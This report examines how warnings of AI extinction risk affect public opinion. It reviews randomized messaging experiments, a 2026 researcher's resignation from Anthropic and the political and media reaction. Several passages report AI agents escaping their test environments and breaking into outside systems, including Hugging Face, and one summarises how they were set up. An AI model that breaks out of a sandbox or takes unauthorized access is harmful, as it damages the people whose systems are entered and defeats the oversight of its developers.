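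A risk that few voters rank first can still influence what lawmakers do. When 86% of people support safety standards and 9% oppose them, a politician who votes for standards takes little political risk, even if hardly anyone would have punished inaction. According to Mills, voters asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 that requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. The bill would still need the signature of President Trump, who has resisted slowing AI down because he fears losing ground to China. Sixty-seven percent of Americans disapprove of how he has handled AI.

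## Experiments: what extinction messages do to people

If a poll finds that people who have read warnings of extinction are more worried than people who haven't, the warnings may not be the cause, because worried people may seek them out. Researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read different texts. With a few thousand people, the groups will have about the same mix of ages, politics and prior opinions, including opinions nobody measured. If their later answers differ by more than chance can explain, the texts caused the difference.

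Asking people whether a text changed their minds is an unreliable way to measure its effect. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, participants spent about three minutes on material about AI's catastrophic risks. Afterward, 79% said they had become more concerned, and 80% more supportive of federal regulation. But someone who has just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and few people remember exactly how concerned they were a few minutes earlier.

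### Headlines about catastrophe and present harms

The largest randomized test of extinction messages examined the claim that they distract people from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

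Hoes and Gilardi showed each participant either five headlines with their opening lines or no headlines. One group's headlines described AI as a threat to humanity, another's covered present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third's covered benefits. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in writing quality or sensationalism.

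Participants then rated possible effects of AI. For the "capability" question, they rated how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realized after the first experiment that this wording might mix up how likely a problem was with how bad it would be, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

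The table shows the difference between people who read the extinction headlines and people who read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning they recorded them before collecting the data. Testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect, so the last column gives P values corrected for the number of tests. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a real effect.

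| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Corrected P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
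| Likelihood of present harms within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Five headlines made catastrophe seem slightly more plausible. Ratings rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's range. On the ten-point scale they rose by about 3% of the range, which was not statistically significant after the correction.

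Ratings of present harms were higher among people who read warnings of extinction in six of the seven relevant comparisons, though most of the increases were small enough to be due to chance. If the warnings distracted readers from those harms, the ratings should have been lower. The warnings may make AI seem more dangerous in general, but reading any news about AI might have the same effect, since the comparison group read nothing.

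The exception is the second experiment, in which extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The third experiment found no such fall, and its result implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop that large. The two estimates differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half of the second sample was British, and its members rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while the third group rated them all. Either difference may have mattered. A simple average of the two estimates gives a fall of about 0.16 points. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that they found no consistent evidence of distraction fits these results better than their title, which flatly denies it.

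The third experiment found that people thought AI more capable of causing present harms than future catastrophes, and thought the present harms more likely, but rated the impact of the two about equally. None of these questions measured worry, although Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that respondents were "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes. It is strange to rate a threat to humanity's existence as no more significant than misinformation. The ten-point scale may explain this, since anyone who gives misinformation a 9 can rate extinction only one point higher.

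### What headlines can't test

A reader can become more worried about extinction and bias at the same time, but a legislative committee that uses its only hearing of the month on superintelligence has none left for biased hiring software. The distraction claim is partly about legislators, journalists and funders, and these experiments studied no one in those roles. Researchers could test the claim on legislators by sending different briefings to randomly chosen offices, then counting the hearings, questions and bills that followed.

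Participants in the experiments also read five headlines just once and answered straight away, while people who follow the news have met the extinction story repeatedly since 2023. Repetition might make the risk feel familiar and therefore credible, or it might bore people. It might also crowd out other subjects, which one reading can't do. Hoes and Gilardi finished collecting data two years before AI agents broke into other organizations' systems, so the headlines described a danger with few real examples at the time. They also measured people's willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article focuses on the ratings.

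### An hour of argument at Harvard

A longer message seems to have more effect, at least on people who want to hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an evening event at Harvard in March 2026 where Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

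Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of them (54) kept the same estimate, while 29 raised theirs and six lowered theirs. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

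The size of the change depended on how much people already knew.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

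The last row is based on only two people, so it isn't evidence that experts find the arguments weaker on a second hearing. It is consistent with Field's small experiment, in which AI researchers responded to a vivid near-future scenario much as they did to an ordinary magazine article. Both results may reflect that people have usually made up their minds about arguments they have already heard.

The Harvard surveys had no control group, so it is hard to tell how much of the 6.4-point rise came from the arguments. After an hour with a speaker, people may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. People who disliked the talk may also have skipped the second survey, which 40 of the 129 first-survey respondents did not complete. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise across all 129 was 4.4 points. The answer choices add further noise because they were ranges such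 as 40–60% and 60–80%, so a move from 59% to 61% counted as 20 points.

Kestin and Soares wrote up the results themselves, and Soares has an interest in showing that his case persuades people. They acknowledge most of these problems. The audience is the most serious problem for generalizing the results, because people who come to hear why AI will kill everyone, and already put the chance at about half, differ from people who only see a headline. A fairer test would pay a random sample of the public to attend and send half of them to a lecture on something else.

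### Which message would make people act

Changing what people think is easier than getting them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025 to see which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each of six themes had three messages: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

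They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random. The respondent picked the strongest and the weakest of the four. Everyone therefore saw each message three or four times on average, against changing competition. A simple way to score such a test is

score = (times picked as strongest − times picked as weakest) ÷ times shown.

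A message that people pick as strongest and weakest equally often gets zero. The method prevents respondents from calling everything important.

Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last. The abstract slightly overstates this last result by calling existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics." In the detailed results, it was the worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

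These scores are relative, because the formula above makes all 18 average out to about zero. The theme that came last might still lead people to contact their representatives, and jobs could have come first even if no message moved anyone. Nobody in the test read a neutral message or signed anything. The test measured which messages people think would make them act, and people are not especially good at predicting that.

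Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages about extinction. In the mental health theme, one unpopular message, about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt reality, lowered the score of the whole theme, which was about zero without it. A badly written extinction message could have had the same effect on the existential risk theme. The themes also overlap, since weapons of mass destruction are among the ways AI might kill everyone. People responded better to the weapons theme than to existential risk, which suggests that the existential risk messages did worse partly because they were abstract.

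The test's designers had a stake in the result. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI's risks. Their co-authors come from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four take the risk of extinction seriously and hope that anger about AI's effects on jobs and children will lead to laws, such as mandatory safety tests, that also reduce that risk. They had reason to want an accurate result, because a campaign built on the wrong message wastes money. But they also wrote the messages, and the result supports the strategy their paper recommends.

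The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng objects to this kind of work altogether. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but not organizations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. He has a point about candor, because a campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about jobs is hiding a reason that voters might want to weigh. His objection doesn't affect whether the scores are right.

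### How concern can rise without leading to action

Hoes and Gilardi's findings and the message test's results can both be right, because a rating and a choice measure different things. Suppose a woman rates her concern about extinction at 5 out of 10 and her concern about her job at 8. After she reads a warning, her concern about extinction rises to 6. An experiment with rating scales would record a clear effect, but if someone asked which issue she would write to her senator about, she would still say jobs. Polls that ask voters to rank AI among other issues can miss a rise in concern for the same reason.

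Messages also tend to affect behavior less than belief. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a text about AI's good effects on the environment, a text about its bad effects, or no text. The negative text lowered people's belief that AI would help the environment by 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100. It raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only about 5 points on a scale of the same length, and lowered people's stated intention to use AI in the future by 9 points. It did not measurably change whether they preferred an AI-enabled thermostat to an ordinary one. The extinction headlines changed belief only slightly, so they may have almost no effect on behavior.

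Some people who hear a warning already support the policies the campaigner wants. The research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to focus groups, whose members supported all six proposed policies, including a "kill switch" and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Since they already agreed, frightening them further could only make them care more, and nobody measured whether it did.

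Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction messages are weak. People push away reminders of their own death. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI rapidly improving itself sounds like fantasy. Finally, they engage more readily with information they can connect to their own lives, which is difficult with an event that has never happened to anyone. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they borrowed these explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI.

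The explanation from fear of death fits poorly with the team's own results. In their focus groups, people repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots, and the team attributes much of the force of the children's theme to such cases. Few reminders of mortality could be more painful to a parent, yet this one did not put people off. The explanation from personal connection fits better, because it covers jobs and children as well as extinction. It can also account for an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, about nuclear war, which is a standard example of a film changing opinion about a threat to civilization. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and that millions of people still remembered bombed cities.

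Engagious found something similar in the summer of 2026. When the firm added the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face to its script, listeners who had treated catastrophic risk as conjecture began to take it seriously. Nobody died in the incident, but a real event gives people something to picture. Most of the listeners had not heard of the incident until then.

But a personal connection may not be enough either. Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action. They thought it was up to them to retrain. A worker who thinks this way may pick the jobs message as the strongest of four and then sign up for a course. People have no comparable step to take against extinction, and one signature seems unlikely to stop a superintelligence. They may need a believable account of how they could help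 before they act on their concern, and neither experiment varied whether its messages gave one.

### Who gives the warning, and what comes with it

None of these studies directly tests the rhetoric of AI companies, which is unusual because the speakers are building the thing they warn about and promise great benefits in the same speech. An experiment could test the effect of the speaker by attributing the same warning to different people, and the effect of the promises by having the same speaker give the warning with and without them. No published experiment seems to have done either with warnings of extinction.

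Engagious's focus groups came closest to comparing executives' warnings with other evidence. The firm's first script cited the chief executives' warnings, which failed to persuade conservatives. The second replaced them with the Hugging Face story, which worked better. But the firm did not assign people to the scripts at random. Between rounds, it also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. The incident was probably more persuasive than the executives, but focus groups can't show by how much, or whether an independent scientist would have been more persuasive than either.

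Engagious also played its groups an optimistic script about AI, and participants disbelieved many of its promises about longer lives, food production and the economy. If people react the same way to an executive who both promises cures and warns of doom, the promises might make the whole speech sound like salesmanship. The promises might also help by showing that the speaker has thought about both sides. Engagious used the optimistic script as the opposition's case, so it has no evidence on how people react when one speaker does both.

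Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) surveyed 1,087 adults. They heard that Musk considers AI a fundamental existential risk, then recorded spoken answers about whether they trusted him to manage it. Most did not trust him, and several brought up, unprompted, the contradiction of warning about AI while building it. A sizable minority thought his intelligence and record made him better suited to the job than most people. Everyone heard the same name, so the answers can't show whether attributing the warning to Musk made it more or less believable.

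*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and showed them statements by public figures without naming the speakers. Altman's claim that AI will bring enormous gains through faster science won agreement from 38% and disagreement from 18%. Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation split respondents 32% to 31%. So people do not reject all optimistic claims about AI, and they prefer the more modest ones. The survey did not test whether naming the speaker changes people's responses, which would have required showing some respondents the names, and none of the statements predicted extinction.

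Brodeur and colleagues did vary the messenger in their environmental study, attributing each text to either a scientist or a news outlet. It made almost no difference. The negative text lowered belief in AI's environmental benefits by 28 points when attributed to a scientist and by 30 when attributed to a news outlet. But neither source makes money from AI. An executive's warning raises a question about motive that a journalist's doesn't, so this result is a weak guide to how people would respond to a warning from Altman or Amodei.

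### A design for testing the companies' message

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could use the extinction statement of May 2023, because company executives, company researchers, independent scientists and at least one member of Congress all signed it. Each participant would read the statement with the name of one real signatory under it, so researchers would not have to invent a quotation. Using Ted Lieu as the politician would require some care, because he is a Democrat and readers may respond to his party.

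Half of the people in each of these four groups would also read a paragraph, attributed to the same speaker, promising cures and economic growth. The researchers would have to either use speakers who have actually made such promises or write the paragraph themselves and tell participants so afterward. The other half would read an equally long paragraph about something dull, such as how chips work, making eight groups in total. A ninth group would read an executive's promises without the warning, and a tenth would read a neutral article about AI.

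Afterward, everyone would estimate the chance that AI will kill all humans by 2100, say how concerned they are, and rank AI among other issues. They would also say whether they think the speaker believes the warning, and how powerful and valuable they expect the company's products to be. To measure action, the researchers could invite participants to sign a real petition and give them a $2 bonus to keep or donate to an AI safety group. The researchers would ask the main questions again a month later.

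The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

*n* = 15.7 ÷ *d*².

*The As-If Machine* (2026) reports experiments on making distant policy risks feel close. They used 300 people per group, enough by this formula to detect a difference of 0.23. Differences between messengers may well be smaller. With 700 people in each of the ten groups, or 7,000 in all, the experiment could detect the following.

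| Comparison | People | Smallest difference it would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Warning alone or with promised benefits | 2,800 on each side | 0.07 standard deviations |
| One messenger or another | 1,400 on each side | 0.11 |
| Executive's promises with or without the warning | 700 on each side | 0.15 |
| Whether promises weaken the warning more from one messenger than from another | 700 in each of four groups | 0.21 |

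Detecting effects on rare actions takes larger groups. If 5% of people would sign the petition after one version and 7% after another, the researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. The comparison of warnings with and without a mention of benefits has enough people for that, but the comparisons between messengers do not. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people, so a sample large enough for both is feasible.

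Such an experiment could also test the weak form of the fear-marketing claim, which examining executives' motives can't do. One group would read an executive's promises together with the warning, and another would read the promises alone. If the first group thinks the company's products are more powerful, the warning helps sell them. If the warning also doesn't make people more willing to sign a petition, it would help the company more than it helps safety, even if the executive meant it sincerely.

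## September 2026: a resignation that made extinction front-page news

The most widely seen warning of extinction from AI probably came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher leaving the industry. Late on September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said the people building AI believe it could "kill us all by the end of the decade." Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views by September 10.

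### What Coxon and his colleagues wrote

Coxon found different faults in his two employers. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Nolan (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly, which is the company's own argument for building AI.

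He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake, and he objected to private companies deciding alone whether to develop such systems, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners." His criticism of Anthropic was therefore mostly a prediction of how it would behave.

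Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested (become his to keep). He told Mills that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. Someone who believes the fear-marketing claim might point out that he still held equity in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of recklessness would be unlikely to raise its value.

Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that the company still had no plan "to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly heading toward one. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*, he also stressed that current models posed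 little risk; he feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers think their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes," possibly in the next few years. He said they continue because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing against less responsible developers. The plan he described is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's systems. This is compatible with Hubinger's remark about having no plan, because nobody knows whether the method will work. A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate."

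The three main statements are easy to merge into a claim that none of the men made, that Anthropic's staff expect AI to kill everyone by 2030. Coxon wrote that it *could*, which requires only a probability above zero. Hubinger gave a probability, but over ten years. If his 10% were spread evenly over that decade, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030, about 4.3 years away, would be

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 4.4%.

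He said more than 10%. Few people who share his view expect the risk to be the same every year, so his real figure for 2030 could be higher or lower. Marks included outcomes other than extinction and gave no number.

Marks also wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. This is one insider's impression, but it is useful because no survey of researchers isolates the staff of these companies. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who considers the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that a "substantial group" of employees at the leading companies hold views like Coxon's, though he was not sure they were a majority. The letter that more than 1,100 employees signed in July is weaker evidence on this point, since it warned that AI might outrun people's ability to control it, and employees could sign it without expecting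 anyone to die.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not comment immediately. A spokesperson later told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open that AI would bring "both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" (*Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*). The spokesperson cited Anthropic's tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow development or strengthen safeguards. The policy had become less reassuring in February, when Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in it, according to The Next Web.

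None of this contradicted Hubinger, whose complaint was about superintelligence. The safeguards Anthropic described apply to present models, which he also considered low in risk. For the future, the company said the industry should adopt "a lawful, verifiable way to work together" to pace the release of powerful models. The word "lawful" matters because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei's first essay on pacing followed within days.

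### A safety alarm, a blunder or a sales pitch

Axios reported that, with Anthropic's share sale only weeks away, many people thought Hubinger's post was either a terrible public relations mistake or calculated fear marketing. The two groups disagreed about whether the post would hurt or help the company, and the later sale could not show which was right. Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt and said that executives expressed fear in private but toned down their language for the press. If this is true, it is strong evidence against the fear-marketing claim, but outsiders have only his word and that of colleagues who agree with him.

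Outside the industry, more people took Hubinger's post as a safety warning. Axios compared it to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company did not know how to make it safe. The comparison explains why the number shocked people who had never seen a p(doom) estimate. But an aircraft engineer could base such a figure on tests and past crashes, whereas Hubinger's was a personal judgment about something that has never happened.

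Journalists disagreed about how much to defer to that judgment. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* argued that dismissing people who see unreleased models would be reckless, but admitted that nobody outside could check their vague warnings. Lambert thinks that working inside these companies distorts people's forecasts, and that many employees, especially at Anthropic, are out of touch. Both can be right, since insiders may know more than outsiders about what a model can do and still judge its consequences poorly.

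Fortune objected that the post left the public anxious and unsure what to do. That is fair with regard to ordinary readers, but Coxon was appealing to other researchers. He asked them whether they should keep working without objecting because "it's happening anyway" or demand different conditions. He also told Fox News that governments should cooperate internationally instead of running an arms race. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, presented the episode as "AI hysteria" in support of regulation.

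Cal Newport, who had accused the companies of "doom trolling" in June, was angrier this time. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he wrote that employees of an American company were claiming to build a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping. He then tried to identify what they feared. An AI agent, he explained, is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Millions of programmers use such agents without harm. Newport thinks the ones that broke into outside systems had hacking tools, a model without its usual guardrails, few limits on the commands they could run, and days to work unsupervised. He argued that the companies could stop developing agents of this kind with almost no loss of revenue, and guessed that they continue because of a quasi-religious faith in superintelligence.

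This is more useful than Newport's June argument because it calls for stopping something specific, for reasons that don't depend on extinction, which he doubts such agents could cause. But he probably misread Hubinger, who said that current models were a small risk and that he feared their self-improving successors. Marks's thread also contradicts the claim about having no interest in stopping, since he wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down." The break-ins happened during tests of what the models could do, and a company that gave up such tests, instead of containing them better, would know less about its own products.

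Two prominent researchers supported the warning. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate," according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Hinton's own estimate was already 10% to 20%, so his view had not changed. Paul Christiano's statement was more informative, because he had long expected AI to develop gradually and people to make it safe. He now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term." His claim was narrower than the extinction warning in Semafor's headline. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die.

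Christiano made the statement as he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. Coxon left the industry, Hubinger and Marks stayed in it, and Christiano took a post at one of the two companies Coxon had accused. All four gave the same danger as a reason for their choice. Whether someone quits is therefore a poor guide to how much risk they see, because the decision depends at least as much on where they think they can reduce that risk.

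### How politicians responded

Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first," according to Axios. Senator Bernie Sanders used the employees' testimony to support his bill, writing that the people who build AI "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). President Trump dismissed the fears.

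The warning also reached British politics. A Labour member of parliament proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models, and Darren Jones, a former minister, called for a treaty to govern the development of superintelligence. Jones wrote to Andy Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, urging the British government to raise the matter at upcoming G7 and G20 meetings. He acknowledged that opinions ranged from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype" before a share sale, and concluded, "Either way, governments must now step in." But if the warnings were only hype, governments might have reason to protect investors, but much less reason to negotiate a treaty on superintelligence.

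Some of this activity had begun before Coxon posted. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had written to Anthropic on August 10 about its models' break-ins. On September 2 he wrote again, this time to Amodei, calling the company's answer "insufficient," partly because it had not released the logs he asked for (Casar, 2026). Casar and Sanders must also have been working on their ban on superintelligence already, since the poll about it that Common Dreams reported came out the day after the resignation. Coxon's warning gave them an audience and something to quote. Cruz's remark is better evidence that the post changed something, because he had not been leading a campaign to stop superintelligence.

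### Why this warning spread

Earlier resignations over safety had drawn far less attention.

| Resignation | What the warning emphasized | Views reported |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade" | Over 150 million by September 10 |

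Coxon's post had about 25 times as many views as Leike's and 150 times as many as Sharma's. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so one person can account for several views, and Huamani's statement that the posts reached more than 100 million *people* overnight is too strong. But repeated viewing would have inflated all three counts, so it can't explain a gap this large.

The wording of Leike's post differed from Coxon's more than Lichtenberg suggests. Lichtenberg calls the two posts nearly identical and explains their different reception mainly by the circumstances. Leike's best-known sentence was a complaint about his company's priorities. Sharma avoided specific accusations and wrote that the peril came "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from several connected crises, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*. Coxon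 said who might die, what would kill them and by when, which a reader could repeat in one sentence.

People who still worked at the company also confirmed what he said. A critic can dismiss one departing employee as disgruntled, but colleagues who agree with him and stay are harder to dismiss. Axios judged that Hubinger's reply made the warning "vastly more explosive." Hourly view counts could test this by showing whether the post spread faster after Hubinger replied, but nobody seems to have published them.

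The publicity was partly planned. According to Lambert, Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Lambert suspects he also asked advocacy groups to share the post. The same day, Joe Rogan's podcast released an episode with Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who had put his equity at risk to speak freely. Lambert calls this opportunistic media coordination and thinks nobody involved expected the result. Such planning can explain a post's early spread more easily than its growth to over a hundred million views.

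Lichtenberg's favored explanation is anger over data centers. People who already dislike an industry are more willing to believe and share bad news about it. Data centers were not a political issue when Hinton left Google in 2023. Three organizations that track opinion found that majorities turned against data centers in February and March 2026, around the time of Sharma's letter. By September, polls found that at least 71% opposed a local data center, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had once welcomed the industry, had moved to restrict it.

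But the timing fits only loosely. Quinnipiac had found 65% opposed in March, a few weeks after Sharma's warning drew little attention, so opposition had grown by only a few points before Coxon's post. Most opponents also cited electricity costs, which have little to do with extinction. The anger may have been necessary for the reaction to Coxon's post, but it already existed when similar warnings got a much smaller response.

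The break-ins that summer may better explain what changed between February and September. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that models had escaped their test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. According to Lambert, OpenAI did not learn of some of the intrusions for weeks. The break-ins served as a recent example for Coxon's claim that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything." Lambert says that earlier warnings failed to catch on, and that these incidents, together with AI's breakthroughs in mathematics, had made it easier for a new warning to spread.

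The evidence that the incidents frightened the general public is mixed. The share of Americans who named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction rose by ten points between December 2025 and August 2026, but most members of Engagious's focus groups that summer had not heard of the Hugging Face break-in. Members of Congress, however, were already writing letters. The incidents had probably prepared lawmakers and reporters more than voters, many of whom may have first heard of the incidents in coverage of Coxon.

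### Availability cascades

An availability cascade may explain some of the story's reach. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use this term for a chain reaction in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so more of them repeat it and others hear it more often. It can start for trivial reasons, such as which accounts share a post first, and it works equally well for true and false claims.

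In a related process, an information cascade, people stop using their own judgment because everyone else's seems to outweigh it. Suppose each person has a private hunch about whether a danger is serious, and such hunches are right 70% of the time. The first two people to speak both say it is serious. A third person has the opposite hunch. If she began with even odds and takes the first two at their word, the odds that the danger is serious are

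(0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7) = 7/3,

or a 70% chance. She therefore agrees with them despite her own hunch, and everyone after her reasons the same way. A million people then agree, but their agreement contains no more information than the first two hunches. Both of those would be wrong in about 16% of the cases where they matched.

The example simplifies how readers behave, and viewing a post isn't the same as agreeing with it, but it still shows why 150 million views are no evidence that Coxon was right. It also suggests that his colleagues' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from strangers who had reached the same view independently, because his colleagues work in the same place and know the same arguments.

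However, a cascade only partly explains the episode. It describes how a post keeps spreading once many people have noticed it, and anyone can use it in hindsight to explain anything that became popular. The content of the warning, the colleagues who confirmed it and the summer's break-ins better explain why so many people noticed this post. Because all three were present at once, a single case can't show how much each contributed.

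### Polls taken within days

Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for POLITICO from September 13 to 15. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant, and 26% called it moderate. The combined share was 63% overall, 70% among Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, and 60% among Donald Trump's.

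Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented this as fear, but 26 of the 63 percentage points came from people who chose "moderate." Someone who agreed with Hubinger's 10% might choose "moderate" or "significant," depending on how they understood the words. The question also gave no time frame.

POLITICO's poll is more valuable for another question, about the executives themselves. About half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make the products look powerful. So the fear-marketing claim, common among commentators, was a minority view among the public. People can think an executive sincere without trusting them. Quinnipiac found later that month that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If the two samples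 are comparable, at least

50 + 74 − 100 = 24%

of Americans distrusted the leaders and still thought that they meant their warnings. The question presented sincerity and marketing as alternatives, however, so it could not identify people who think that the warnings are both.

48% said that AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue for the benefits. A CBS News poll published on September 18 found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They were optimistic about some things, including scientific advances, but pessimism was stronger overall.

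These results don't show what effect Coxon had, because a poll taken after an event can't measure its effect unless the pollster asked the same question beforehand. Comparing POLITICO's 63% with earlier polls gives conflicting answers, mostly because the questions were worded differently. Jain reported in June that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, which would imply a rise of 36 points. In October 2025, 53% told YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity one day, which would imply a rise of ten points. In 2023, at least 75% in each party said that AI could someday threaten the human race, which would imply a fall of at least 12 points.

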